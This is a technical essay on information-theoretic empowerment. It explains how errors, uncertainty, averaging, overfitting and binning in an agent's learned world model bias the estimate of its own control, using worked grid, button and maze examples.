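# How errors and uncertainty in an agent's world model distort its estimate of its own empowerment

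## Empowerment and the model it is computed from

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what happens next. It can be applied to an animal, a robot or a program in a simulated maze, because it requires only a set of actions and a set of states that can follow them. Empowerment is high when different actions reliably lead to different states, and zero when the choice of action has no effect on which state follows. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea in *Empowerment* (2005) while looking for one quantity that could underlie many particular drives. For example, sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a person's bank account all give the agent more options.

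An agent that computes its own empowerment needs to know what each of its actions would do. It seldom knows this exactly, because it relies on a world model that was learned from limited experience and is wrong in places. Errors in the model lead to errors in the estimate, which can leave out control that the agent has or include control that it lacks.

### Mutual information and capacity

The definition comes from the theory of communication. A sender puts a signal into a channel, noise may alter it, and a receiver sees what comes out. For empowerment the signal is the action and the output is the state that follows. The channel is then a table: for a given starting state, it lists the probability of each outcome under each action. (The 2005 work takes the agent's sensor reading as the output. This is the same thing as the state when the agent can see everything.)

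Entropy, written H, is uncertainty in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has 1 bit of it, and four equally likely outcomes have 2. The mutual information between the action A and the next state S′ is the uncertainty about the next state before anyone knows the action, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets the first term as the variety of states the agent can reach and the second as the unpredictability that remains after it acts. Control requires a large first term and a small second term. A roulette wheel has many possible outcomes, but a gambler has no control over them because no bet changes where the ball lands.

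Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, so an agent with narrow habits would score low even where it had many options. The definition therefore takes the best case. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing actions, and empowerment in a state s is the capacity of the channel that starts there:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Suppose an agent with four moves stands in the corner of a room, where walls block two of the moves. If it picks evenly among the four, it stays put half the time and the mutual information is 1.5 bits. If it instead makes the three possible outcomes equally likely, the mutual information rises to its maximum of log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits, which is the agent's empowerment. The agent need never choose its moves this way. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment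 as Intrinsic Motivation*, stress that empowerment concerns what an agent could do, and that the action distribution that maximises mutual information differs from the one an empowerment-driven agent follows.

In the simplest numerical example, from the same paper, an agent on an infinite grid knows its position and can move up, down, left or right without error. Its four actions have four different outcomes, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If the intended move instead happens with probability p, and each of the other three with probability (1 − p)/3, then by symmetry it is still optimal to choose the four actions with equal probability, and H(S′) stays at 2 bits. But the entropy of S′ given the action, which is subtracted from H(S′), increases. At p = 0.70 it is 0.70 × log₂(1/0.70) + 3 × 0.10 × log₂(1/0.10), or about 1.36 bits, which leaves an empowerment of about 0.64 bits.

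| Chance of the intended move | Chance of each other move | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.017 | 1.63 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Empowerment falls steeply as p drops below 1. When the controls work 85 times in 100, the agent has already lost more than two fifths of its empowerment. The slope of the curve is log₂(3p/(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1, so a small error in estimating p from data can greatly distort the empowerment estimate when p is near 1. A model that puts p at 1 when the true value is 0.95 overstates empowerment by 0.37 bits. The same five-point error at a lower p, 0.45 instead of 0.40, overstates it by only 0.06 bits.

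Most channels lack this symmetry, so researchers find their capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with all actions equally likely, measures how far each action's outcomes differ from the average outcome, and shifts probability towards the actions whose outcomes differ most. It repeats these last two steps until the estimate settles; Klyubin and colleagues ran it to a precision of 0.0001 bits. That precision applies only to the arithmetic, so a wrong table still gives a wrong capacity.

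### Several steps ahead

One step is often too short a horizon to tell one place from another. The n-step form of empowerment treats a whole sequence of n actions as one large action, and looks at the state that follows the last of them:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, calculated this for a grid agent that can move in four directions or stand still. Without walls, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which gives 2.32 bits for one step, 3.70 for two and 5.93 for five. With walls, empowerment depends on where the agent is. In a maze of 10 by 10 cells, the five-step values ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells).

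This is the open-loop version, in which the agent commits to the whole sequence before it starts. Some recent work lets each action depend on what has happened so far. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) does this for a human who watches the state while acting. The open-loop form is simpler, but the number of sequences still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Five actions over five steps make 3,125 sequences, which end in only 61 different cells.

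An agent that builds the n-step channel from one-step predictions also applies its model n times. Suppose each move succeeds with probability 0.85, but the model assigns a probability of 0.95. The chance that five moves in a row succeed is then 0.44 in the world and 0.77 in the model.

### Where the channel comes from

These calculations all depend on the channel, which the agent gets from its forward model, p(s′ | s, a), the predicted probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent does not need to understand how its whole world works. To compute empowerment in one state, it needs only the transitions that its action sequences can bring about from there. For one-step empowerment on the four-move grid, that means four rows of a table, one for each move. But the relevant data are also local, so an agent may have recorded thousands of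 moves elsewhere and still have tried each move from this cell only once, or never.

The early work avoided the difficulty by assuming a correct model. Klyubin and colleagues evolved sensors for an agent in a simulated world they had written themselves, so they could calculate the channel exactly. This was reasonable for their purpose, because an outside program used empowerment to score the fitness of each design and the agent itself, as they remark, did not need to know anything about it. The assumption starts to matter when the agent calculates its empowerment itself.

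Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) acknowledged in *Keep Your Options Open* that most of their experiments needed a "detachable" world model, one that let them return the system to a situation and try again. To measure empowerment in a pole-balancing task, they ran all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes from 625 slightly different starting points. A physical robot can't be reset this way. In their one hardware experiment, a Sony AIBO robot dog set its head to a random tilt every two seconds, a thousand times, while an infrared sensor recorded the distance to whatever was in front of it. They used the observed frequencies to estimate the channel. Without any knowledge of the robot's surroundings, the estimate ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits, depending on how finely they sorted tilts and distances into bins. Some of that spread is legitimate, since finer bins register finer differences, but they also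 leave fewer readings in each bin. The sample was small enough that, when they later evolved a simple memory for the robot, they added a penalty to offset accidental correlations between the memory's state and the actions.

The 2014 paper returned to assuming an exact model. Its agent lived in a Minecraft-like block world. When lava spread, the agent built islands, dug caves or dammed the flow, and it never touched the lava in about fifty trials. Much current work cannot assume an exact model. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to estimate empowerment from a fixed set of recorded transitions. They cannot check predictions against the environment during training.

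### Objective and subjective empowerment

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish objective from subjective empowerment. Objective empowerment is the capacity computed from the true dynamics, the control an agent could have in principle. Subjective empowerment is computed from the agent's own forward model and represents the control it believes it has. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their survey *Empowerment*, had already noted, without using these terms, that an agent computes only an approximation of its own empowerment, which the quality of its world model can skew. The 2008 paper used "objective" and "subjective" differently, to describe how much the agent knows about its current state. In that sense, an agent with perfect sensors has no gap between its objective and subjective empowerment, however bad its forward model.

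Wilson and colleagues observe that the more accurate an agent's beliefs are, the closer subjective empowerment comes to objective empowerment. This is right as a claim about where learning ends up, but the converse fails, so a correct empowerment estimate is no evidence of a correct model. Consider again the reliable grid, this time with a forward model that swaps left with right and up with down, so that all its predictions are false. The four actions still have four distinct predicted outcomes, so subjective empowerment is 2 bits, exactly the objective value. Capacity depends only on how well the outcomes distinguish the actions, not on which outcome belongs to which action.

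Their worked example is a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed by a coin toss. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. At the start, the predicted outcome of going left or right is the same, an even chance of cheese or shock, so the two count as one action. Visiting the cue is the second distinguishable action, which gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment. After it visits the cue, all three actions have different predicted outcomes, and its empowerment rises to 1.585 bits. An agent that enters an arm first is trapped there with 0 bits. They take this as support for the general hypothesis that exploratory action increases empowerment.

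In this example, Wilson and colleagues set the agent's transition probabilities to the true ones and treat the coin toss as part of the world's randomness, so subjective and objective empowerment are equal by construction. For an onlooker who had seen where the cheese went, the three actions have three different outcomes from the beginning, and the agent's empowerment is 1.585 bits before it moves. The agent's own figure is 0.585 bits lower because it doesn't know how the coin landed. Learning does not always raise the estimate. A grid agent that assumes its controls are perfect, and then discovers that they work 85 times in 100, has to lower its estimate from 2 bits to 1.15.

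### Ignorance, noise and the single table

From the onlooker's view, the coin in the maze is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which dynamics are true. More data can remove this uncertainty, but not transition noise (also called aleatoric uncertainty), which is randomness in the world itself.

Randomness in the environment and the agent's ignorance of it can produce identical predictions. Imagine two cells on the grid. The first is sheer ice, where every action slides the agent to one of the four neighbouring cells at random. The second has four unmarked buttons that each lead reliably to a different neighbour, but the agent doesn't know which button leads where. In both cells, its best prediction for every action is a probability of one quarter for each neighbour, so the empowerment it computes, which is the channel capacity of those predictions, is zero. That value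 is correct on the ice and will remain so. The true empowerment in the button cell is 2 bits, and the agent can learn what all four buttons do by pressing three of them, returning to the cell after each press. Salge and colleagues raise this concern in words, noting that an empowerment-driven agent will avoid a state that looks noisy, when perhaps it has not explored the state enough and would do better in the long run by exploring it.

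An agent's estimate of its empowerment therefore depends heavily on how it reduces its uncertainty to one table. It can use an averaged model, which averages the predictions of all candidate models, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) takes a similar approach to things the agent cannot observe. It carries the agent's belief forward through every possible action sequence and computes empowerment from the resulting predictions. Alternatively, the agent can use a fitted model, a single best guess that it treats as certain. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) includes a simple example, which it compares with its own estimator. This method counts how often action a in state s led to each later state, divides by the number of times the agent took a in s, and computes the mutual information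 from those fractions. If the agent has tried an action only once, the table gives the observed outcome probability 1 and does not show that this figure comes from a single trial.

Averaging lowers the estimate, as in the button example, whereas fitting can raise it above the true value. When Salge and colleagues considered the effect of learning and incomplete models in 2014, they wrote that beyond qualitative insights "not much is known about the theory", and that nobody had yet studied the theory in detail. Does a faulty model raise or lower the estimate, and how does an agent that trusts the estimate then act?

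## Why averaging over possible models lowers the estimate

An agent with several candidate models can either average their predictions and compute empowerment once, or compute empowerment for each model and average the results. The first method never gives a higher estimate than the second, and usually gives a lower one. For mutual information, the gap has an exact formula, which also shows that some kinds of ignorance do not lower the estimate.

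### What the averaged model loses

Write Θ for the unknown dynamics. Each possible value θ is one candidate model, a complete channel from actions to next states, and the agent gives it probability p(θ). The derivation starts from I(A; S′, Θ), the information that the action A shares with the next state and the dynamics taken together. The chain rule of information theory splits this quantity in two ways:

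I(A; S′, Θ) = I(A; Θ) + I(A; S′ | Θ)

I(A; S′, Θ) = I(A; S′) + I(A; Θ | S′)

If the agent chooses its action independently of Θ, then I(A; Θ) is zero, and the two lines combine into

I(A; S′ | Θ) = I(A; S′) + I(A; Θ | S′)

The left side is the average mutual information under the candidate models, and I(A; S′) is the mutual information under the averaged model. The second is therefore lower by exactly I(A; Θ | S′), which is never negative. This term measures how much, on average, also learning the true dynamics would help an observer who sees the outcome and tries to work out which action the agent took.

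The independence condition is mild, since an agent can't base its choice on a fact it doesn't know. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) puts empowerment and several other motivations into one Bayesian framework, in which the agent's future actions are independent of the unknown parameters given its past experience. The condition could fail if the agent estimated its channel from records of someone else's behaviour, because that person may have known more about the dynamics and acted on that knowledge. Salge and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2013 survey by defining the channel through interventions, in which the agent sets the action itself and observes what follows.

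Suppose that in some state an agent can press one of two buttons. One always lights a red lamp and the other always lights a green lamp, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Its empowerment is 1 bit under either possible wiring. If it thinks the two wirings equally likely, its averaged model gives each button an even chance of lighting red or green, so its estimate is 0. The lost term accounts for the whole bit, because an onlooker who sees the red lamp can work out which button the agent pressed only if they also know the wiring.

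Now suppose the agent is 90% confident in one wiring. The averaged model predicts the expected lamp with probability 0.9 for each button. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the estimate is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The missing 0.47 bits equal the agent's remaining uncertainty about the wiring. In general, the loss can be smaller than that uncertainty but never larger.

### Ignorance that costs nothing

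It can be smaller because not all ignorance about dynamics blurs the difference between actions. The lost term has a second form:

I(A; Θ | S′) = I(S′; Θ | A) − I(S′; Θ)

I(S′; Θ | A) is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty. *EUBRL* (2025), a method for exploration in reinforcement learning, computes it for each action as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the candidates' predictions. The formula above takes this measure and subtracts I(S′; Θ), which is how much someone who didn't see the action would learn about the dynamics from the outcome. When the two terms are equal, averaging doesn't lower the estimate, however uncertain the agent is about the dynamics.

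The same algebra applies when the unknown is the agent's current state. Salge and colleagues note that their grid agent loses all of its 2 bits if it has no idea where it starts, because it then can't predict its coordinates after any move. If it has narrowed its position down to two neighbouring cells, however, the estimate returns to the full 2 bits. No cell is one move away from both, so the four moves have eight possible outcomes between them, each produced by only one move. The agent still can't predict exactly where any move will take it, but its uncertainty lowers the estimate only if it makes different actions share predicted outcomes.

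### From mutual information to capacity

Empowerment is a capacity, so the result has to survive the step of choosing the best action distribution. It does. Take the distribution that is best for the averaged model. With that distribution, the identity puts the averaged model's mutual information at or below the candidates' average. Each candidate's own capacity is at least as high as the mutual information it gets from a distribution chosen for a different channel. Therefore

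capacity of the averaged model ≤ Σ p(θ) × capacity of model θ

The 2013 survey states this inequality for an agent that is unsure which state the world is in, and credits the proof to Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*. It also describes how a robot with limited memory may group situations together and learn one channel for each group. If the robot's actions have different effects in situations within the same group, the merged channel looks noisier and the robot's empowerment estimate is lower.

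An agent could avoid the loss by not averaging predictions. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* includes a scheme in which the agent draws one candidate model at random, according to its beliefs, and evaluates its actions as if that model were true. If the agent estimated empowerment this way, the average over many draws would approach the right-hand side of the inequality.

In the T-shaped maze of Wilson and colleagues, the agent's estimate rises by 0.585 bits when it visits the cue, and the two steps of the argument together account for this rise. Under the averaged model, the best distribution gives the cue a probability of one half and splits the other half between the arms. If the position of the cheese were known, that distribution would yield 1.5 bits, so averaging loses 0.5 bits. The remaining 0.085 bits come from the choice of distribution, because the best distribution for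 a known position gives all three actions equal probability.

In this example the agent doesn't know a hidden state, the position of the cheese, but its beliefs about transitions are correct, so the maze does not test what happens when an agent has learned the wrong dynamics. Some of the agent's ignorance does not lower the estimate. At the start, the agent can't predict whether the cue will read "left" or "right", but neither reading can be mistaken for cheese or a shock, so the cue still counts as a separate option. Wilson and colleagues also report that the effect disappears in the standard software version of the maze. There the agent observes its own position along with the reward, so every action leads to a different set of observations, and empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent visits the cue. The agent knows no more about the cheese than before, so whether that ignorance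 lowers the estimate depends on what the designer counts as an outcome.

The inequality compares the averaged model's empowerment with the average empowerment of the agent's candidate models, so the estimate can still exceed the true value. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that button 1 turns a light red and button 2 turns it green, and assigns 10% probability to a fault that makes both buttons turn it red. The averaged model gives 0.76 bits, below the candidates' average of 0.9 bits. But if the fault is real, true empowerment is 0 and the estimate is too high.

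The agent can resolve its uncertainty by pressing button 2. It assigns a 90% probability to the green lamp coming on, which would raise its estimate to 1 bit. Otherwise, the estimate falls to 0. The expected estimate after the test is therefore 0.9 bits, up from 0.76. In general, more information about a situation can't lower the agent's expected estimate, calculated from its own beliefs, although a particular observation can lower the estimate. This partly supports Wilson and colleagues' hypothesis that exploratory action increases empowerment. The support is only partial because exploring usually changes the agent's situation too, as it does for the agent that discovers what is in an arm of the maze by getting stuck there.

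### Why the averaged model can't tell ignorance from noise

The two-button state has the same averaged model as a state in which the buttons do nothing and a fair coin determines which lamp lights. The icy cell and the cell with four unmarked buttons also share an averaged model. A better estimator of capacity can't recover the difference within either pair, because averaging removes it before the estimator runs.

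In general, a prediction made by Bayesian averaging does not distinguish uncertainty about the model from randomness in the world. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, and describes the epistemic uncertainty, which is about the bias, as "averaged out". An agent that thinks all biases are equally likely predicts heads with probability one half, and so does an agent that is certain the coin is fair.

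The difference does appear in predictions about more than one event. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two agents that both predict tails with probability 1/3. The first believes the tosses are independent, each with that bias. The second believes the coin either always lands heads (probability 2/3) or always lands tails (probability 1/3). The first agent predicts ten tails in a row with probability 1 in 59,049, and the second with probability 1 in 3. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same test to image classifiers by asking for two labels of the same image at once. In its ImageNet experiment, adding a small network designed to represent ignorance hardly changed the quality of single predictions but greatly improved joint ones. Accuracy on single predictions is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can separate ignorance from noise.

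The order of operations therefore matters for empowerment over several steps. Suppose each button press lights a new lamp in a row, either red or green, and the lamps stay lit. After ten presses the state records ten colours, so an agent that knew the wiring would have 10 bits of empowerment. An agent that doesn't know the wiring gets 9 bits if it works out the result of each whole sequence under each possible wiring and then averages. It can't choose the first lamp's colour, but it can choose whether each later lamp matches the first. If it instead averages the one-step model and then applies that average ten times, it gets 0 bits, because this treats the wiring as if it were redrawn before every press. Not knowing a single fixed fact should lower the estimate by 1 bit in total, but the step-by-step calculation subtracts 1 bit for every press.

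In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues asked how an agent could tell truly random states from those it doesn't yet know well. Part of the answer, as the coin-flip comparison shows, is that the agent has to keep more than the averaged table.

### How the estimate recovers with data

The estimate recovers as the agent gathers data. Suppose four actions lead with certainty to four different states, so the true empowerment is 2 bits. The agent learns by counting outcomes, with a uniform Dirichlet prior for each action. This prior treats every possible set of outcome probabilities as equally likely, which amounts to starting each outcome's count at one instead of zero. After n trials of an action, the agent has seen the same outcome n times. It predicts that outcome with probability (n + 1)/(n + 4) and each of the other three with probability 1/(n + 4).

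| Trials of each action | Predicted chance of the true outcome | Estimate (bits) | Noise the agent expects (bits) | Epistemic uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.56 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.56 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.45 | 1.32 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 96 | 0.97 | 1.76 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The estimate recovers slowly. After 16 perfect trials of each action (64 in total), the agent's estimate matches that of one whose controls really fail 15% of the time. After 384 trials in total, it is still 0.24 bits below the true value.

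The last two columns split the shortfall using the subtraction from *EUBRL*. Expected noise is the average entropy of the candidates' predictions, and epistemic uncertainty is the rest of the averaged prediction's entropy. Averaging can lower the estimate by no more than the epistemic uncertainty in the last column, which is a small part of the shortfall. After four trials the estimate is 1.55 bits too low, and averaging accounts for at most 0.23 bits of that. If the agent chose its actions equally often and averaged the candidates' mutual information instead of their predictions, its estimate would still be at most 0.68 bits.

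Most of the shortfall comes from the prior. Nearly all sets of outcome probabilities are noisy, so an agent that starts by thinking them all equally likely expects a noisy world and needs many trials to learn otherwise. In the formula, this counts as expected transition noise, although the world contains none and more data would remove it. An agent that assumed every action has one certain outcome would reach 2 bits after a single trial of each. A compromise is to start the agent's counts lower. If they start at a quarter, the estimate reaches 0.45 bits after one trial of each action, whereas if they start at one, it takes four trials of each. A low estimate in a learned model can therefore come from averaging, from a prior that expects noise, or from real noise, and the estimate alone isn't enough to tell which.

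### Whether the low value is a mistake

Whether the low value is an error depends on what the agent uses it for. Suppose that, in the two-button example, somebody names a colour and the agent wins a bet if it lights the lamp of that colour with one press. An agent that doesn't know the wiring wins half the time whichever button it presses, just as it would if a coin flip decided which lamp lit. So 0 bits is the correct measure of what this agent can bring about on purpose with one press.

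*On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) defends averaged predictions on similar grounds, because they represent what one currently knows about the outcome even though they mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Wen and colleagues prove a related result: if a decision will be scored only on certain outcomes, an agent that predicts those outcomes well enough loses little by acting on its predictions. When the decision is scored on a single press, the relevant predictions are about that press, and the averaged model supplies them.

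Now suppose the bet runs for ten rounds with the same wiring, and the agent remembers what it sees. It wins the first round half the time, learns the wiring whether it wins or loses, and wins the other nine. Its expected total is 9.5 wins, compared with 5 if a coin decides the lamps. The one-step estimate at the start is 0 bits in both cases, so an agent that used it to choose between the two rooms would have no reason to prefer the one where it can soon win every time. Wen and colleagues likewise conclude that accurate single predictions are not enough to choose well in bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.

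The low value is therefore right if the agent must act once, but not if it can try a button and remember what happened. Memory alone is not enough. In the T-maze, an agent learns where the cheese is by entering an arm, but can never use that knowledge. The agent must also be able to return to the choice, or face another like it, and must not lose more by testing than it gains from what it learns.

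Standard open-loop empowerment always treats the agent as unable to learn along the way, because it fixes the whole action sequence in advance. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* states this explicitly. Its agent lives on a grid with two food sources that fill and empty at random, and it can see whether a source has food only by standing on it. When the agent computes empowerment five steps ahead, it ignores anything it might observe on the way. In the version where visits don't deplete the food, a full source stays full from one step to the next with probability 0.8, and an empty one refills with probability 0.2. An agent that is certain a source is full now therefore gives it a probability of only 0.54 of being full in five steps. That is a fair prediction if the agent has to commit to its actions now, but if it will reach the source on step three and can then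 change its plan, the prediction understates what it will know and therefore what it will be able to do.

Salge and colleagues suggested in 2013 that an agent that modelled how exploration affects its own model might start to explore just by maximising its computed empowerment. The two-button state supports this, because an agent that predicts what its estimate will be after one test press gets 1 bit for the unknown wiring and still 0 for the coin. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) uses a cruder method that needs no such prediction and gives the highest possible empowerment score to the states with the most uncertain predictions.

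## Why a single fitted model can report control that does not exist

An agent that fits a single model to its data and treats that model as certain tends to overestimate its control, because it mistakes chance differences between outcomes for effects of its actions. An agent that averages over all the models it considers possible tends to underestimate its control.

### Chance differences that look like control

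In the earlier example of a cell of sheer ice, every action slides the agent to one of four neighbouring cells at random, so its empowerment there is 0. If the agent tries each of its four actions once from that cell and uses the observed frequencies as its table, every action in the table has a single outcome with probability 1. The capacity of the table is then the logarithm of the number of different cells the agent reached. The four slides can turn out in 256 equally likely ways.

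| Different cells reached | Ways this can happen | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 84 | 1 |
| 3 | 144 | 1.585 |
| 4 | 24 | 2 |

The average estimate is 1.41 bits. The agent correctly estimates zero bits only if all four slides end in the same cell, which has a 1 in 64 chance. It is six times as likely to estimate the full 2 bits.

The inequality for averaged models explains why fitted models tend to overestimate capacity. Capacity is a convex function of the channel, so an averaged model never has a higher capacity than its candidates have on average. Here the candidates are all the tables the agent could have ended up with, one for each way its trials might have gone, weighted by their probabilities. Their average is the true channel, because an observed frequency is, on average, equal to the true probability. The true capacity is therefore at most the average of the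 fitted capacities.

The argument assumes the agent has tried every action at least once. An untried action has no frequencies, and an agent that leaves it out of the table may miss an option it has.

The size of the overestimate depends on how noisy the world is. The next table shows this for the four-move grid, where the intended move happens with some probability and the other three split the remaining probability equally. The agent again tries each move once.

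| Chance of the intended move | True empowerment (bits) | Average estimate (bits) | Overestimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.78 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

When nothing is random, a model fitted to one trial of each action gives the exact empowerment, whereas the agent with a uniform prior estimated only 0.08 bits from the same data. But as the controls go from perfect to useless, true empowerment falls by 2 bits, while the fitted model's average estimate falls by only 0.59. Although the estimates are too high on average, about one agent in twenty underestimates its empowerment when the controls work 85% of the time, because it sees at most two different outcomes.

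### How quickly the bias shrinks

For a fixed action distribution, there is a standard formula for the bias. If the agent has |A| actions and |S| possible outcomes, and makes N trials in total, then observed frequencies overstate the mutual information by about

(|A| − 1)(|S| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives this from an older entropy estimation result credited to Miller, Basharin and Harris. A small sample tends to look more orderly than its source, so observed frequencies understate the entropy of a variable with k possible values by about (k − 1)/2N. (This is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The ln 2 comes from converting to bits, since one nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits.) Mutual information can be written as H(A) + H(S′) − H(A, S′). The action and outcome together have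 more possible values than either alone, so the last term, their joint entropy, has the largest shortfall. This term is subtracted, so its shortfall raises the result.

An agent chooses its own actions, so it knows their distribution and only has to estimate the outcomes. Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha (2010) analyzed this case in *Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage* and found the same average bias. They were studying computer security, where capacity measures how much an eavesdropper could learn about a secret input from a visible output. They built a table from trial runs and applied the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to it, as an agent does when it learns its own channel.

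One of their tests shows how easily a small positive capacity can mislead. They sent three messages at a time through a remailer, a program that forwards messages in a way meant to hide who is writing to whom, to test whether the order in which messages left revealed the order in which they had arrived. After 1,000 runs, the fitted table had a capacity of 0.023 bits. For six possible input orders and six output orders, the formula gives about 0.018 bits even if nothing leaks, so they concluded that they had no evidence of a leak.

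A chi-squared test can check whether an estimate is compatible with zero capacity. If the actions have no effect, 2N times the estimated mutual information in nats, where N is the number of samples, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (|A| − 1)(|S| − 1) degrees of freedom. For an agent on the ice that has tried each action ten times, any estimate below about 0.3 bits is compatible with having no control. A rule of thumb is to collect many more samples than the number of actions times the number of outcomes.

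That is easy for one step on a grid but not for several. Over five steps, the grid agent has 3,125 possible action sequences and can end in any of 61 cells. If noise allows any sequence to end in any of those cells, and the agent estimates the five-step table directly from trials, it needs about 1.35 million trials to reduce the bias to 0.1 bits. It can avoid most of these trials by learning a one-step table and applying it five times, but then errors in that table carry over into every sequence.

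Subtracting the expected bias works when data are plentiful. On the ice, the formula estimates the bias at 0.16 bits after ten trials of each action and 0.016 after a hundred. After a single trial of each, it gives 1.62 bits, which is more than the average estimate, so the corrected average would be below zero. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) measured the same failure in neural networks. The correction averaged 0.114 bits in well-filled tables, where it made little difference, and 3.739 bits in sparse ones, where it pushed the result as low as −3.169 bits, although mutual information can't be negative. Other standard corrections, including two designed for sparse data, also failed on the sparse tables, but the values they produced weren't obviously impossible.

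The correction can also remove real control. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) points out that the factor (|A| − 1)(|S| − 1) applies if every combination of action and outcome occurs in the data. In the cell with four unmarked buttons that each lead reliably to a different neighbour, only four of the sixteen combinations occur, and the fitted table is exact after one press of each button. Subtracting 1.62 bits would reduce a correct estimate of 2 bits to 0.38 bits.

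A better formula cannot fix this with so few trials. On the ice, the agent reaches four different cells 9% of the time, and its data are then identical to those of an agent with reliable buttons. Any correction computed from the table alone must therefore produce the same estimate for both agents. The agent needs either more trials or prior knowledge of how noisy such places usually are.

### Sparse data and fine distinctions

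The bias also differs between states, so it can change how the agent ranks them. Suppose that on a narrow strip of ice, every action slides the agent to one of two cells at random. After one trial of each of four actions, the average estimate is 0.875 bits, compared with 1.41 on the open ice. The agent has no control in either place, but it would rate the open ice higher because chance outcomes can differ in more ways there.

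*Inhibition does not affect the timing code for vocalizations in the mouse auditory midbrain* includes a case where the estimated information was not real. The study measured how much information a neuron's responses carry about the sound an animal hears. As a check, it also used randomly generated responses that had nothing to do with the sounds, so the true mutual information was 0. Sorting these responses into more classes still raised the estimate, and making their timing less precise lowered it.

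An agent in a continuous world runs into the same problem when it sorts positions or sensor readings into bins so fine that most contain one reading or none. Salge and colleagues warn in their 2013 survey that each action may then appear to have its own unique outcome. The estimate reaches its maximum, log₂|A|, in every state, and no longer measures the agent's control in any of them. Resizing the bins to hold about the same number of readings doesn't necessarily help, because each bin can still have too few.

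Binning can create false differences in empowerment even with unlimited data. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent on a line that moves in steps of 0.2 and rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.5, a step left takes it to 1.3, which rounds to 1, and a step right takes it to 1.7, which rounds to 2, so the agent appears to have 1 bit of empowerment. At 1.0, both steps round to 1, so it appears to have none. The line is the same at both places, so the difference would be real only if the agent's sensor actually rounded in this way.

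### The maximisation inside the estimate

The standard formula applies to an action distribution fixed in advance, but empowerment uses whichever distribution gives the highest value for the fitted table. On the ice, with one trial of each action, the average estimate is 1.32 bits if the agent weights its actions equally and 1.41 bits if it uses the distribution that maximizes the estimate. The difference is small here because equal weighting already gives each of the four actions a quarter of the weight. The difference can be much larger when there are many actions and only a few look different.

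In an example from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, 99 of 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chose evenly among all 100, the mutual information would be only about 0.05 nats (0.08 bits), because the agent would rarely pick the unusual action. Capacity is 0.69 nats (1 bit), because the agent can choose between two outcomes. The paper uses this example to argue for capacity over mutual information with equally likely actions, since capacity reflects an option even when it is hidden among many useless ones.

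Now suppose that all 100 actions actually lead to the same state, and the differing prediction is a mistake. True empowerment is 0, but this one wrong prediction raises the estimated capacity to 1 bit. With equally likely actions, the same error raises the mutual information by only 0.08 bits.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm does this in one step. Each action starts with a weight of 0.01. The algorithm multiplies the mispredicted action's weight by 100, because its predicted outcome is so far from the average, and multiplies the weights of the other 99 actions by 1/0.99. The mispredicted action then has a weight of 1, and the others have a combined weight of 1. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the mispredicted action half the probability.

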